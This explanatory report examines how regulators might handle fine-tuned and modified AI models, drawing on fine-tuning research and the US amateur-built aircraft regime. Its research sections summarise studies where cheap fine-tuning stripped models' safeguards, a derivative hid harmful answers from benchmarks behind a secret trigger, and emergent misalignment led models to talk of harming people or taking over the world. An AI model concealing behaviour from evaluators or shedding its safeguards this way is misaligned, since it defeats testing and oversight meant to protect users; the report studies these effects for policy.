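# How regulators might treat modified and fine-tuned AI systems derived from approved models

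## Approval, modification and fine-tuning: the basic ideas

When someone other than the original maker changes a product that has passed safety tests, it becomes unclear whether the approval still holds and who is responsible for any harm. Aviation and road-vehicle authorities have dealt with this problem for decades. It is newer in artificial intelligence, where it arises most often when a company trains an existing AI model further for its own purpose. Few governments approve general-purpose AI models before release, so much of the subject concerns rules that nobody has yet written.

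Suppose a company that supplies software to hospitals downloads a language model whose developer has published test results, including whether the model refuses requests for dangerous help and how often it makes up facts. The supplier trains the model further on a few thousand discharge letters so that it can draft new ones in the style doctors use. The letters improve, but the new version also answers some questions about lethal doses that the original refused, and it states doubtful claims with more confidence. Nobody at the supplier intended these changes, and nobody checked for them because the published results seemed sufficient. However, those results describe the original model, not the version the hospital is using. This example is invented, but *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which further training on harmless, commonly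 used data accidentally weakened models' safeguards.

### What a modifier changes

A model of this kind is a large collection of numbers, called weights, together with software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave by reading its weights, so testers judge it mostly by running it. Strictly speaking, their results apply only to the weights they tested.

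The company that first trained a model is the original developer. Anyone else who changes the model is a modifier (Williams and colleagues write "downstream developer", and the European Union "downstream modifier"), and the changed version is a derivative model. Fine-tuning, the hospital supplier's method, means training an existing model further, usually on far less data than its first training. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 study of 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, traces family trees of models that users have fine-tuned, merged, quantized or fitted with adapters. Merging combines the weights of several models. Quantizing stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper machines. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works alongside the originals.

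Some changes leave the model's weights as they are. A modifier can write standing instructions that precede every user's question (a prompt), connect the model to a search engine or a patient database, or build software around it that splits a job into steps and feeds the model's outputs back in (scaffolding). Williams and colleagues count all of these as modifications. In support, they describe work by Davidson and colleagues on techniques applied after the first training, including scaffolding and prompting. Most of the techniques raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute (the arithmetic used to train a model) would have done. A rule that covered only retraining would miss an autonomous agent built on unchanged weights, but one that covered every prompt would apply to a large share of the businesses that use AI. Williams and colleagues deliberately keep their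 definition broad and leave regulators to narrow it as a separate task.

How the modifier gets access to the model also matters. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The modifier uploads training examples, and the developer runs the fine-tuning and hosts the resulting model. This lets the developer screen the examples, filter the outputs, prohibit some changes and switch off the derivative model if necessary. The developer can do none of this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and modify a private copy. The original developer may never learn that the derivative exists and cannot recall it.

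Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier who holds the weights may be better equipped to find and repair a fault than one who can only send in data and look at what comes back, so changes made through a company's service are not necessarily safer. In both arrangements, the hospital supplier does not know in detail how the original developer trained the model, and the developer cannot foresee every use of it, such as writing discharge letters.

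### Three routes into use

Where a law does require approval before use, the approval usually takes one of three forms.

Under type approval, an authority examines a design once, and its approval covers every unit built to that design. Aviation authorities call the approval document a type certificate. Type approval spreads the cost of testing over thousands of units, but it depends on the units being alike. AI models meet this condition better than cars do, because downloaded copies of a model are identical to the last digit until someone modifies one.

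Individual approval covers one particular vehicle or aircraft after inspection. It suits one-off items, such as a car somebody has imported or built in a garage, but an inspector has to spend time on each one. It is a poor fit for software because anyone can copy the approved item a million times at almost no cost. An individual approval of the hospital supplier's model would become a type approval as soon as the supplier sold the model to a second hospital, unless the authority limited the approval to a single site.

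An experimental tier instead permits designs that no authority has approved, but limits who may use them, where and for what. Amateur-built aircraft are the best-known example. The public is protected mainly by limited exposure, with much less assurance about the product itself. Under such a tier, the hospital supplier might be allowed to run its model only on old letters, or on new ones that a doctor reads in full before signing. These limits may be harder to enforce for a model than for an aircraft, because a model file can be copied and used in thousands of places at once.

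All three are forms of permission before use, unlike duties that apply during use and liability that follows harm. A duty requires a company to do things such as keep records, report incidents and answer investigators, but the company doesn't need prior approval. Liability arises when someone has been hurt and a court decides who pays. In the hospital case, an approval rule would keep the supplier from installing the model until an authority had examined it. A duty would let the supplier install it right away but require it to report the first dangerous letter. Liability law would matter only once a patient had taken a wrong dose and sued, and the court had to choose among the supplier, the hospital and the original developer. These tools can only partly replace one another. A reporting duty does not prevent the first accident, and a judgment against a small supplier may be worthless if the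 supplier has no money.

### How far AI models are "approved" at the end of 2026

Most general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks and go into many products, are subject to duties but don't need approval. The EU has gone furthest in imposing such duties. Its AI Act requires developers of these models to supply documentation, and developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and keep them secure. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), these rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now investigate and fine developers that break them, but developers need no permit to release a model. The Act also applies to those who modify a model if the training compute they use exceeds a threshold set by the Commission.

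In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The federal government has kept to voluntary arrangements. President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a scheme under which developers could give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. One clause states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. Officials finished the scheme in August but had still not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026).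 At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed further commitments on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes these as a sign that the country will stick to self-regulation.

Even the voluntary scheme may exclude the models that outsiders can alter most freely. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three people familiar with the policy, that the scheme would not apply to open-weight models.

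Britain has no approval requirement either, and its government does not want one. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone.

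Yet "no permission needed" overstates how free American developers have been in practice. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a government directive against their use by foreign nationals. The company complained that the directive did not specify the security concerns, in a statement quoted by ABC News in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (June 2026) reported. The department then lifted the restrictions on both models, and access resumed on 1 July, according to Moon (2026) in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. OpenAI similarly limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners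 at the government's request, and officials approved each one, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Gao cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the result a "soft compliance" system, in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

So a kind of case-by-case permission exists for a handful of the strongest models, but it lacks a published standard, which is what makes an approval useful to a modifier. Under the June order, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered" using a classified test of hacking ability. A modifier whose changes had made a model better at hacking would have to ask the government whether it now counted as covered. Congress may yet adopt something firmer. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington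 block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill with that power, but it is not law.

Approval in the full sense applies only to particular uses and services, mainly medical devices and, in China, chatbots offered to the public. Most other models have no licence, but modifying them can invalidate test results or the developer's published safety claims.

### How many derivative models there are

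In March 2025, Williams and colleagues put the number of modifiers in the thousands and expected it to grow, because fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as a model's original training. Derivative models are easier to count. In *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 2 million public models on its site and 13 million users, who increasingly make derivatives. Its August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, and 82,506 of Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to Fortune (August 2026), but Hugging Face counts only those on its own site.

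Roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day appeared there in the first seven months of 2026. An authority that spent one working day examining each would need more than 300 full-time examiners for this family alone.

Such counts exaggerate the task because they give a repackaged copy the same weight as a model retrained for medicine. The third-largest source of derivatives on the site is an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune versions of other people's models. Downloads are a better guide to use, and they suggest that substantial changes are common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face and models with continued general training for another 16 per cent, against 4 per cent for quantized ones. Another 7 per cent of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of changes. These complicate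 the task further, because the modifier started from another modifier's work and the developer who ran the original tests is at least two steps away.

It is also unclear whether so much examination would improve safety much. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", though they add that it is hard to prove that a modification caused a given harm.

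### Four questions for every regime

If no authority can examine every derivative, the law has to define which changes require a new approval. Many laws refer to a "substantial modification", but each defines it differently. The trigger might be the amount of retraining, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, since a small amount can be enough to remove safeguards. It might be a new purpose, such as moving from office letters to medical ones. Or it might be a change in behaviour, which is what regulators care about, but detecting one requires the testing that the trigger was meant to limit.

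The duty to act on the trigger could fall on the modifier, who knows the change, or on the original developer, who knows the model. Williams and colleagues expect that rules on original developers will be necessary, for instance to make them build in safeguards and restrict some modifications, and that modifiers will need direct rules where they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Rules on original developers look much weaker for open-weight models, because developers cannot easily enforce restrictions on copies they cannot see.

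Who pays for testing affects which companies stay in business. A fixed fee might well exceed what the hospital supplier spent on fine-tuning, while a multinational would barely notice it. Charging the original developer instead gives it a reason to forbid all modifications, including useful ones.

The last question is who bears the risk if the change turns out badly. Someone who builds and flies their own aircraft accepts the risk, but also imposes it on the people below, who did not choose it. A patient whose discharge letter was written by a fine-tuned model has not chosen the risk either, and usually will not know that a model was used.

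## How fine-tuning changes a tested model

The hospital supplier relied on test results for a model that it had since changed. Those results may no longer apply to the changed model. Researchers have measured three effects of fine-tuning, each of which can happen without the others. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so that a model answers requests it used to refuse. It can add capability, which makes the answers more useful to everyone, including criminals. It can also change how a model behaves on subjects that were not in the new training data.

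### Weakened safeguards

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's API, and a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 directly, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through the Alpaca collection, the share of answers given a 5, the most harmful score, rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama 2. A second collection, Dolly, did somewhat less damage. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. When the researchers used deliberately harmful examples instead, they removed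 most of GPT-3.5's safeguards for less than 20 US cents.

Those models are old, but the effect persists in newer ones, though it is smaller on average. *SafeGene* (2026) reports results for five model families, each fine-tuned for four ordinary tasks. On average, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 32.2 per cent on the original models to 39.9 per cent after fine-tuning, a relative increase of about a quarter.

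Researchers only partly understand why some harmless data weakens a model's safeguards more than other harmless data. According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), safeguards last longer when the developer's safety-training data is less similar to the modifier's data. Modifiers can seldom check this similarity because developers rarely publish their safety data.

Retesting a fine-tuned model may not settle whether it is safe, because test results are inconsistent. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for checking and repairing fine-tuned models, cites an audit of published models in which results differed between benchmarks even within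 a model family. A modifier who runs one benchmark once may therefore pass by luck.

A dishonest modifier can deliberately hide a model's harmful behaviour from a test. Qi and colleagues built a derivative that gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 4.2 per cent of the standard harmful requests, but to 63.3 per cent when a condition known only to its makers was met. An authority that tested the derivative with a public benchmark would have passed it.

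Well-meaning modifiers can partly repair the damage with little effort. Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data and cut GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 31.8 to about 20 per cent, still far above the original 5.5. *SafeGene*, which proposes a reusable add-on, reports an average attack success rate of 28.4 per cent, slightly lower than for the unmodified models, with no loss of accuracy on the tasks.

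### Resistance to tampering

None of this helps against someone who wants to remove the safeguards. Researchers have proposed many ways to make a model's refusals survive hostile fine-tuning, usually testing them against an attack of fixed length, but anyone who has the weights can keep training past that point. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) did this with six defences on four open-weight models. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. One defence did keep harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks also damaged the model's general ability. Still, the researchers advise against treating any of the defences as durable protection.

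A more promising approach is to leave the dangerous knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used automatic filters to remove biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the total training compute, and the models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences.

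However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for instance through a search tool, and no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined this with fine-tuning. Filtering also probably works better for specialised knowledge than for fraud or deception, which a model can learn from ordinary text. Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets for its open-weight model gpt-oss, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

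As of the end of 2026, refusals are therefore a poor basis for approving an open-weight model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a modifier could make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, which limits how often this happens but not what a determined person can do.

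### Added capability

A model that stops refusing is only as dangerous as its knowledge and abilities allow, so it also matters how much a modifier can add to them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, devised a common measure for this, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C is then improved, and an unimproved model would have needed compute C′ to do equally well, the gain is C′ divided by C.

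Their examples show that a large gain can take little extra compute. Training Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools took about 0.1 per cent of its original training compute. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken at least 20 times as much compute to train. Another team fine-tuned a model on cleaned scientific text, using about 10 per cent of the original compute. The gain was more than 67 on mathematics tests but only about 5 on tests of science and engineering more broadly.

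These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published scores instead of running their own experiments. The figures also mostly describe narrow skills. Learning to use a calculator, for example, doesn't make a model 20 times better at everything. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise argues that fine-tuning with less than a tenth of the original compute can greatly improve a model at particular tasks but seldom makes it much more capable in general.

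Developers now do much of this work themselves before release, which may leave less for a modifier to gain. In the best test of this, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could before the company published it in August 2025. They used OpenAI's own best training methods and assumed an expert adversary who had perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time but could not have built such a model from scratch.

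Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become better at the subject. But it beat o3, OpenAI's strongest comparison model, on only one internal test, by a single point, and it still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. Scores on professional-level contest problems rose by less than the margin of error, and no version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time and tools, that OpenAI had already tried to train away.

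According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the worst version did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means meaningfully helping a novice create a known threat. OpenAI then released the model.

This kind of test is more useful to a regulator than an ordinary one because it gives a rough upper limit on what all the model's derivatives can do. If OpenAI's specialists could not push gpt-oss past a threshold, a hospital supplier is unlikely to do so by accident. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats such testing as a necessary step before any open release.

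The true ceiling may be higher, though. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not fine-tune rival open models in the same way. Someone may find a better method next year, while the weights are still in circulation. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of capability considered hazardous. OpenAI also relied partly on comparing the new model to those already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that, under this approach, a series of releases could each add little capability but together reach a dangerous level. OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result itself.

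### Changes outside the subject of the training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can unexpectedly change its behaviour on unrelated questions. In work released in 2025 and later published in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes spoke of harming people or taking over the world when asked questions unrelated to programming. A version trained on secure code gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this effect "emergent misalignment". A model is "misaligned" when its behaviour departs from what its developers and users want.

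*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions for each field, with one set of correct answers, one of subtly wrong answers and one of absurdly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, so skimming the training data is an unreliable way to catch the problem.

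They attribute it to the characters that a model learns to imitate. In its initial training, a model is trained on a lot of fiction, satire and abuse, so it learns to write as a villain as well as a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes villainous writing more likely, since a villain would give such advice, and the model also takes on the character's other traits. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that fit this account. Strengthening one of them made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models and matched them to web pages about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that the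 relevant structure can be located before any bad fine-tuning, so it is unlikely to be just a by-product of that fine-tuning.

Researchers still dispute how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original rate of about 20 per cent came from eight questions picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. It produced misalignment in GPT-4o and did so consistently in two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three other open models became misaligned in one of two runs, and the remaining seven in neither. Misalignment also tended to appear late, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least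 90 per cent of what the model had learned. Modifiers who hold the weights and test during training can use this approach, but API customers often cannot inspect the intermediate versions.

The choice of bad data matters too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, a Llama model of the same size trained on insecure code showed the effect in only one run.

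Some of the measurements may be partly noise. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, reports misaligned answers at rates of 4.5 and 5.9 per cent after training on odd but harmless preferences, about the same as others had found after training on malicious code. Either harmless oddity is enough to cause misalignment, or the usual test labels a few per cent of almost any fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned. Measurements may also understate the change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) finds that a low overall rate can hide a large shift in one kind of behaviour.

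Claims that fine-tuned models are easy to repair also need care. Wang and colleagues returned GPT-4o almost to normal with only 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw an equally quick recovery in a smaller open model trained on financial advice, but the recovery largely disappeared once they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

Few businesses would knowingly train a model on bad advice, and the amounts needed are large. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, mild misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health answers, or three-quarters of the code, were wrong. Data generated by another model is harder to judge, because an inspector may see nothing wrong with it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write lists of numbers and removed any with sinister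 associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining lists could still make another model misaligned.

Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, studied models that their makers had adapted for medicine in good faith, which is closer to the hospital's case. Doshi put 200 real patients' questions to three medical models and three general ones. Three AI judges rated the answers for six kinds of risky language, such as telling a patient to stop a drug. Average risk was almost the same for all six models, between 1.24 and 1.43 on a scale of 0 to 5. But two of the medical models mentioned high-risk drugs less often and made overconfident statements more often than their general counterparts. The third, trained on clinical instructions, gave fewer doses and was no more overconfident than its counterpart.

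This closely matches the invented example, but the evidence is weak. The judges agreed least on those two categories, overconfidence and high-risk drugs. Also, one of the two overconfident models derives from a different original model than the one Doshi compared it with, so fine-tuning may not explain the difference.

### Whether the size of a change predicts its effect

The experiments give little support for allowing small changes without scrutiny and examining only large ones when the concern is weakened safeguards or unexpected behaviour. Regulators would like to work this way, and the EU does something similar by setting its threshold at one-third of the original training compute.

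The cleanest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned the same model on paired datasets with the same questions and the same number of examples, so the compute was about equal. The datasets differed only in whether the answers were correct, and that determined whether the model became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein limited how far each example could shift GPT-4o's weights, which doesn't change the amount of computation. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance on the task.

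The cost of fine-tuning is no better a guide to how much it changes a model. Fine-tuning that cost a few cents removed most of GPT-3.5's safeguards, while OpenAI's far more expensive attempt to make gpt-oss good at hacking barely changed its scores. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which its researchers considered extreme, used about 0.05 per cent as many tokens as the models' original training. Compute rises roughly in line with tokens, so a threshold of one-third of the original training compute would be some 600 times higher than what that attack used.

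The size of a modification still matters somewhat. Zloczower and colleagues and Schreiber and Goldstein both found that, within a single run on harmful data, more training usually does more harm. This pattern is doubtful for harmless data, since Qi and colleagues saw no steady increase in harm when they repeated the Alpaca training. The case for counting compute is stronger for capability. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute, either in training or in use, and general improvements seem to need far more than narrow ones. A compute threshold could therefore identify modifiers who have built something close to a new model, but it would miss nearly all of those who have damaged an existing model's safeguards.

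The original model may be a better predictor of misalignment after fine-tuning than the change itself. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models), and that models which began better aligned lost more alignment. They caution that the second result may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning, but if it holds, a good score for the original model is no reason to skip the retest. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how it would answer particular questions afterward. Developers might one day use this method to warn modifiers which tests to repeat, but so far it is only a research result.

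### How often fine-tuning causes harm

Most fine-tuning is probably harmless in practice, although nobody has measured this properly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, correct training data caused no broad misalignment. With ordinary text written by people, misalignment appeared only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Doshi's medical models were no riskier overall than the general ones.

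The evidence lacks a random sample of the derivatives that people actually use. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a November paper, comes fairly close by testing public fine-tuned models from Hugging Face. But its researchers picked them by hand from popular families of very small models and included some whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. They acknowledge that this selection is biased, so the paper cannot show what share of the site's models are less safe than their originals.

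A model's score can also worsen without anyone being injured. The benchmarks count answers to harmful requests, which lead to injury only if someone makes such a request and acts on the answer. Doctors asking for discharge letters will rarely make one. A rise in confident mistakes would matter more to them, and most safety benchmarks do not measure that.

Williams and colleagues searched for real harm from modified models in early 2025, and the closest evidence they found involved images. People had modified open image generators such as Stable Diffusion to produce more realistic deepfakes, and newspapers had reported fake pornography of real people and fake political videos. Williams and colleagues thought it plausible that modified models had made some of these but could not confirm it for any of them. Press reports of misuse tend to omit which model was involved and whether anyone had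 altered it.

The scarcity of cases is therefore weak evidence of safety. To blame fine-tuning for a dangerous discharge letter, an investigator would have to run the same notes through the original model and the derivative several times each and compare the results. The investigator can do this only if the supplier has kept the exact version in use that day.

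## Amateur-built aircraft: the rules and the safety record

Most small aircraft in the United States come from manufacturers that hold a type certificate for the design. Since 1952, the federal government has also let people fly aircraft they have built themselves, even though no authority has approved the design. These "homebuilts" are a good test of the experimental tier because thousands have flown for decades and investigators have counted the accidents. The fullest account is *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules.

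### From kit to test flight

A homebuilt aircraft flies on a special certificate in the "experimental" category. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification for Amateur-Built Aircraft*, the applicant must show that an individual or group made the "major portion" of the aircraft, that they did so for education and recreation, and that the aircraft meets acceptable aeronautical standards.

"Major portion" means more than half of the fabrication and assembly tasks, so builders call this the 51 per cent rule. If a kit arrives with 40 per cent of the tasks done, the builder can pay others to do just under 10 per cent more. The rule concerns who did the work and why, not whether the aircraft is safe. It keeps manufacturers from using the category to sell uncertified finished aircraft.

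Early builders worked from their own designs or from plans they shared. The first kits appeared in the 1970s, and by 2011 about 77 per cent of the builders in a large survey had bought one. Some "quick-build" kits still satisfy the rule, though one manufacturer claims they cut building time by 35 to 40 per cent. The FAA publishes a list of kits that leave the buyer enough work to do, but it does not evaluate whether they make an airworthy aircraft. A buyer could easily mistake a place on the list for a safety approval.

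Builders do not have to notify the FAA before starting. FAA guidance suggests applying for registration 60 to 120 days before the aircraft is finished, with a notarised statement that the builder has done the major portion of the work. An FAA inspector, or a private representative authorised by the FAA, examines the aircraft only once, after it is complete. The inspector reviews the building log and photographs, and checks that the controls, engine, propeller and instruments work.

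By then the skin hides much of the structure. Until 1990, American rules also required an inspection before the builder covered it. When the NTSB wrote its study, Canada still required that inspection, along with a notice of intent before work began and a fuel-flow test.

After the inspection, the aircraft receives its certificate and enters Phase I, a period of test flying. The pilot must stay within an assigned area, over open water or thinly populated land with little air traffic, and may carry only people essential to the flight, which usually means flying alone. Phase I normally lasts at least 25 hours if the aircraft has a certified combination of engine and propeller, and at least 40 otherwise. The pilot is supposed to learn how the aircraft handles at every speed and in every manoeuvre it will perform, and to write a flight manual from the results.

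Phase I ends when the builder signs a statement in the logbook that the hours are complete and the aircraft has no hazardous characteristics. No official has to see the test plan, the results or the manual. Under the much stricter British rules of the time, a test pilot from the Civil Aviation Authority had to agree to the plan and to the person flying it, then accept the results.

If the owner later makes a major change to the aircraft, it must go back to Phase I testing for at least five hours. The new design does not need approval, because the original design was never approved.

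### Limits that remain

Phase II usually lasts for the rest of the aircraft's life. The owner may now leave the test area and take passengers. But the aircraft must avoid busy airways and densely populated areas unless air traffic control directs it there or it is high enough to land in an emergency without endangering anyone below.

Owners may not carry people or goods for pay, though the FAA can make exceptions for flight training. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2012), a letter to the FAA that followed the study, quotes this ban from section 91.319 of the federal aviation regulations. The same section requires the pilot to warn everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental.

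Almost anyone may maintain a homebuilt, but it needs an inspection every year. The builder can get a repairman certificate to do the inspection, while other owners generally have to hire a certified mechanic. The repairman certificate names one person and one aircraft, so a buyer cannot take it over, but the aircraft's airworthiness certificate transfers with the sale, normally without a new inspection.

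### How much more dangerous homebuilts are

For its study, the NTSB compared accident records for homebuilt aircraft from 2001 to 2010 with those for similar factory-built aircraft. It then investigated in detail all 224 homebuilt accidents of 2011, which involved 227 aircraft because three were collisions between two homebuilts. The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), the main organisation for American homebuilders, supplied a survey with 4,923 usable responses from builders and owners. The investigators also talked to builders, kit manufacturers and FAA officials.

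Homebuilts made up almost 10 per cent of the general aviation fleet (roughly, civil aircraft outside airline and charter service) and flew about 4 per cent of its hours. In 2011 they had about 15 per cent of its accidents and 21 per cent of its fatal ones. The rates for 2010 show the same pattern:

| Accidents in 2010 | Homebuilt | Similar factory-built | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, per 100,000 flight hours | 21.17 | 9.49 | 2.2 |
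| Fatal, per 100,000 flight hours | 5.27 | 1.56 | 3.4 |
| All, per 1,000 aircraft | 9.07 | 5.54 | 1.6 |
| Fatal, per 1,000 aircraft | 2.26 | 0.91 | 2.5 |

The gap is wider per hour than per aircraft because the average homebuilt flies less. Over the whole decade, homebuilts had about four times as many fatal accidents per hour as the factory-built group.

These rates are less precise than they look. The flight hours come from an annual FAA survey, so if the survey missed some homebuilt flying, the rate for homebuilts is too high. In accident records, homebuilts had also been mixed up with other experimental aircraft. In 2010 the head of the FAA said that homebuilts accounted for 27 per cent of accidents, but the number of homebuilt accidents fell when the NTSB and the FAA checked the records.

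Errors of this kind are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Homebuilts would have to have flown more than three times as many hours as the survey estimated for their fatal accident rate to fall to the factory-built level. The NTSB also thinks it probably overstated the accident rate of the comparison group, because it counted only that group's personal and business flying, so the true gap might be wider.

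### Engines, handling and early flights

Structural failures were uncommon in amateur-built aircraft. From 2001 to 2010, the leading causes of homebuilt accidents were engine failure and loss of control in flight. Each accounted for about 23 per cent of homebuilt accidents, compared with about 14 per cent each in the factory-built group. Loss of control accounted for 44 per cent of fatal homebuilt accidents.

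Many of the engine failures in 2011 came from small installation mistakes. A coolant hose fitting came off one engine, and on another a badly placed clamp wore through an oil line. In April, a four-seater that had flown for about four hours caught fire over Ohio because of a loose fuel fitting, and the pilot landed in a pasture. The NTSB concluded that testing the fuel system before the first flight would prevent some of these accidents, and it recommended that the FAA require such a test.

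Certified engines also failed in amateur-built aircraft. Of the 57 aircraft whose engines failed in 2011, 40 per cent had engines of a certified type. An engine's certificate does not cover the fuel lines and cooling that an amateur fits around it. Converted car engines did worse, accounting for 23 per cent of the failures but only 15 per cent of all the accident aircraft.

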